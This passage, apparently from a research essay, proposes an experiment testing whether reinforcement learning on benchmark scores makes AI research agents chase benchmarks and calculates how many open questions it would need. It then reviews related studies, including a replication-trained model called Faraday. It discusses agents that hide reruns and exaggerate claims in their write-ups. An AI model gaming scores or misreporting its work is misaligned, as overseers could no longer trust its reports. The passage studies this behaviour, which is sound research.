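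Each kind of training would need several independent runs, since two runs of the same recipe can produce models that behave quite differently. All the models would get the same scaffold, instructions and budget for two sets of tests: unfamiliar scored tasks with hidden data, and open questions from unpublished papers. Reviewers would judge the models' papers on the open questions without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers would also compare every write-up with the agent's records to count undisclosed reruns and exaggerated claims.

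If training on scores teaches benchmark chasing, the first group should do better than the programming group on scored tasks and worse on open questions. If it teaches research skills that transfer, the first group should do better on both. If the groups differ only on scored tasks, the weaknesses Kirgis and colleagues saw probably have another cause.

The open questions would be the expensive part. Suppose that reviewers score papers from 1 to 6, and that the difference between two models on the same question has a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need about

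n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.5² ≈ 31 questions

Kirgis and colleagues had two. At $3,000 per attempt, 31 questions for two models would cost $186,000 in model use alone, and every additional training run would add to that. Each paper should also have more than one reviewer, because when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A small open model would be cheaper to train and run, but if it failed every open question, there would be no difference to measure.

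### The nearest studies so far

Si and colleagues compared a model before and after training on research scores, but only on the score it was trained to raise. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) automatically generates large numbers of research tasks, each with a starting program and an evaluator that returns one number. It trains agents on these tasks with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so its results would not settle what reinforcement learning on scores does. The tasks could still be used to train the first group in the experiment.

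*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) gives a design that the scored tests could follow. Agents such as Claude Code with Opus 5 choose data and settings to improve a language model over five rounds, and the final scores come from benchmarks that are never in the agents' environment. The agents' own weights stay fixed, so the results describe existing agents and not the effect of training them.

The closest match is *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the company Inherent Laboratories. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion weights, to reproduce results from published papers. Faraday plans the work and directs a much larger coding agent based on GPT-5.5. They trained it on 242 machine learning tasks and tested it on 68 tasks that apply AI to other sciences, to see whether the skill carried over to a new field. Faraday and the coding agent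 together did better than the coding agent alone.

That gain could come from the training or from having a second model plan the work, so the relevant comparison is with the same 27-billion-weight model before training. Faraday's reward also came from a language model that graded each attempt against a list of criteria, which may lead to different behavior than training on a benchmark score. Replication often requires working out details that a paper left vague, but the agent starts with a question already chosen and an answer already reported.
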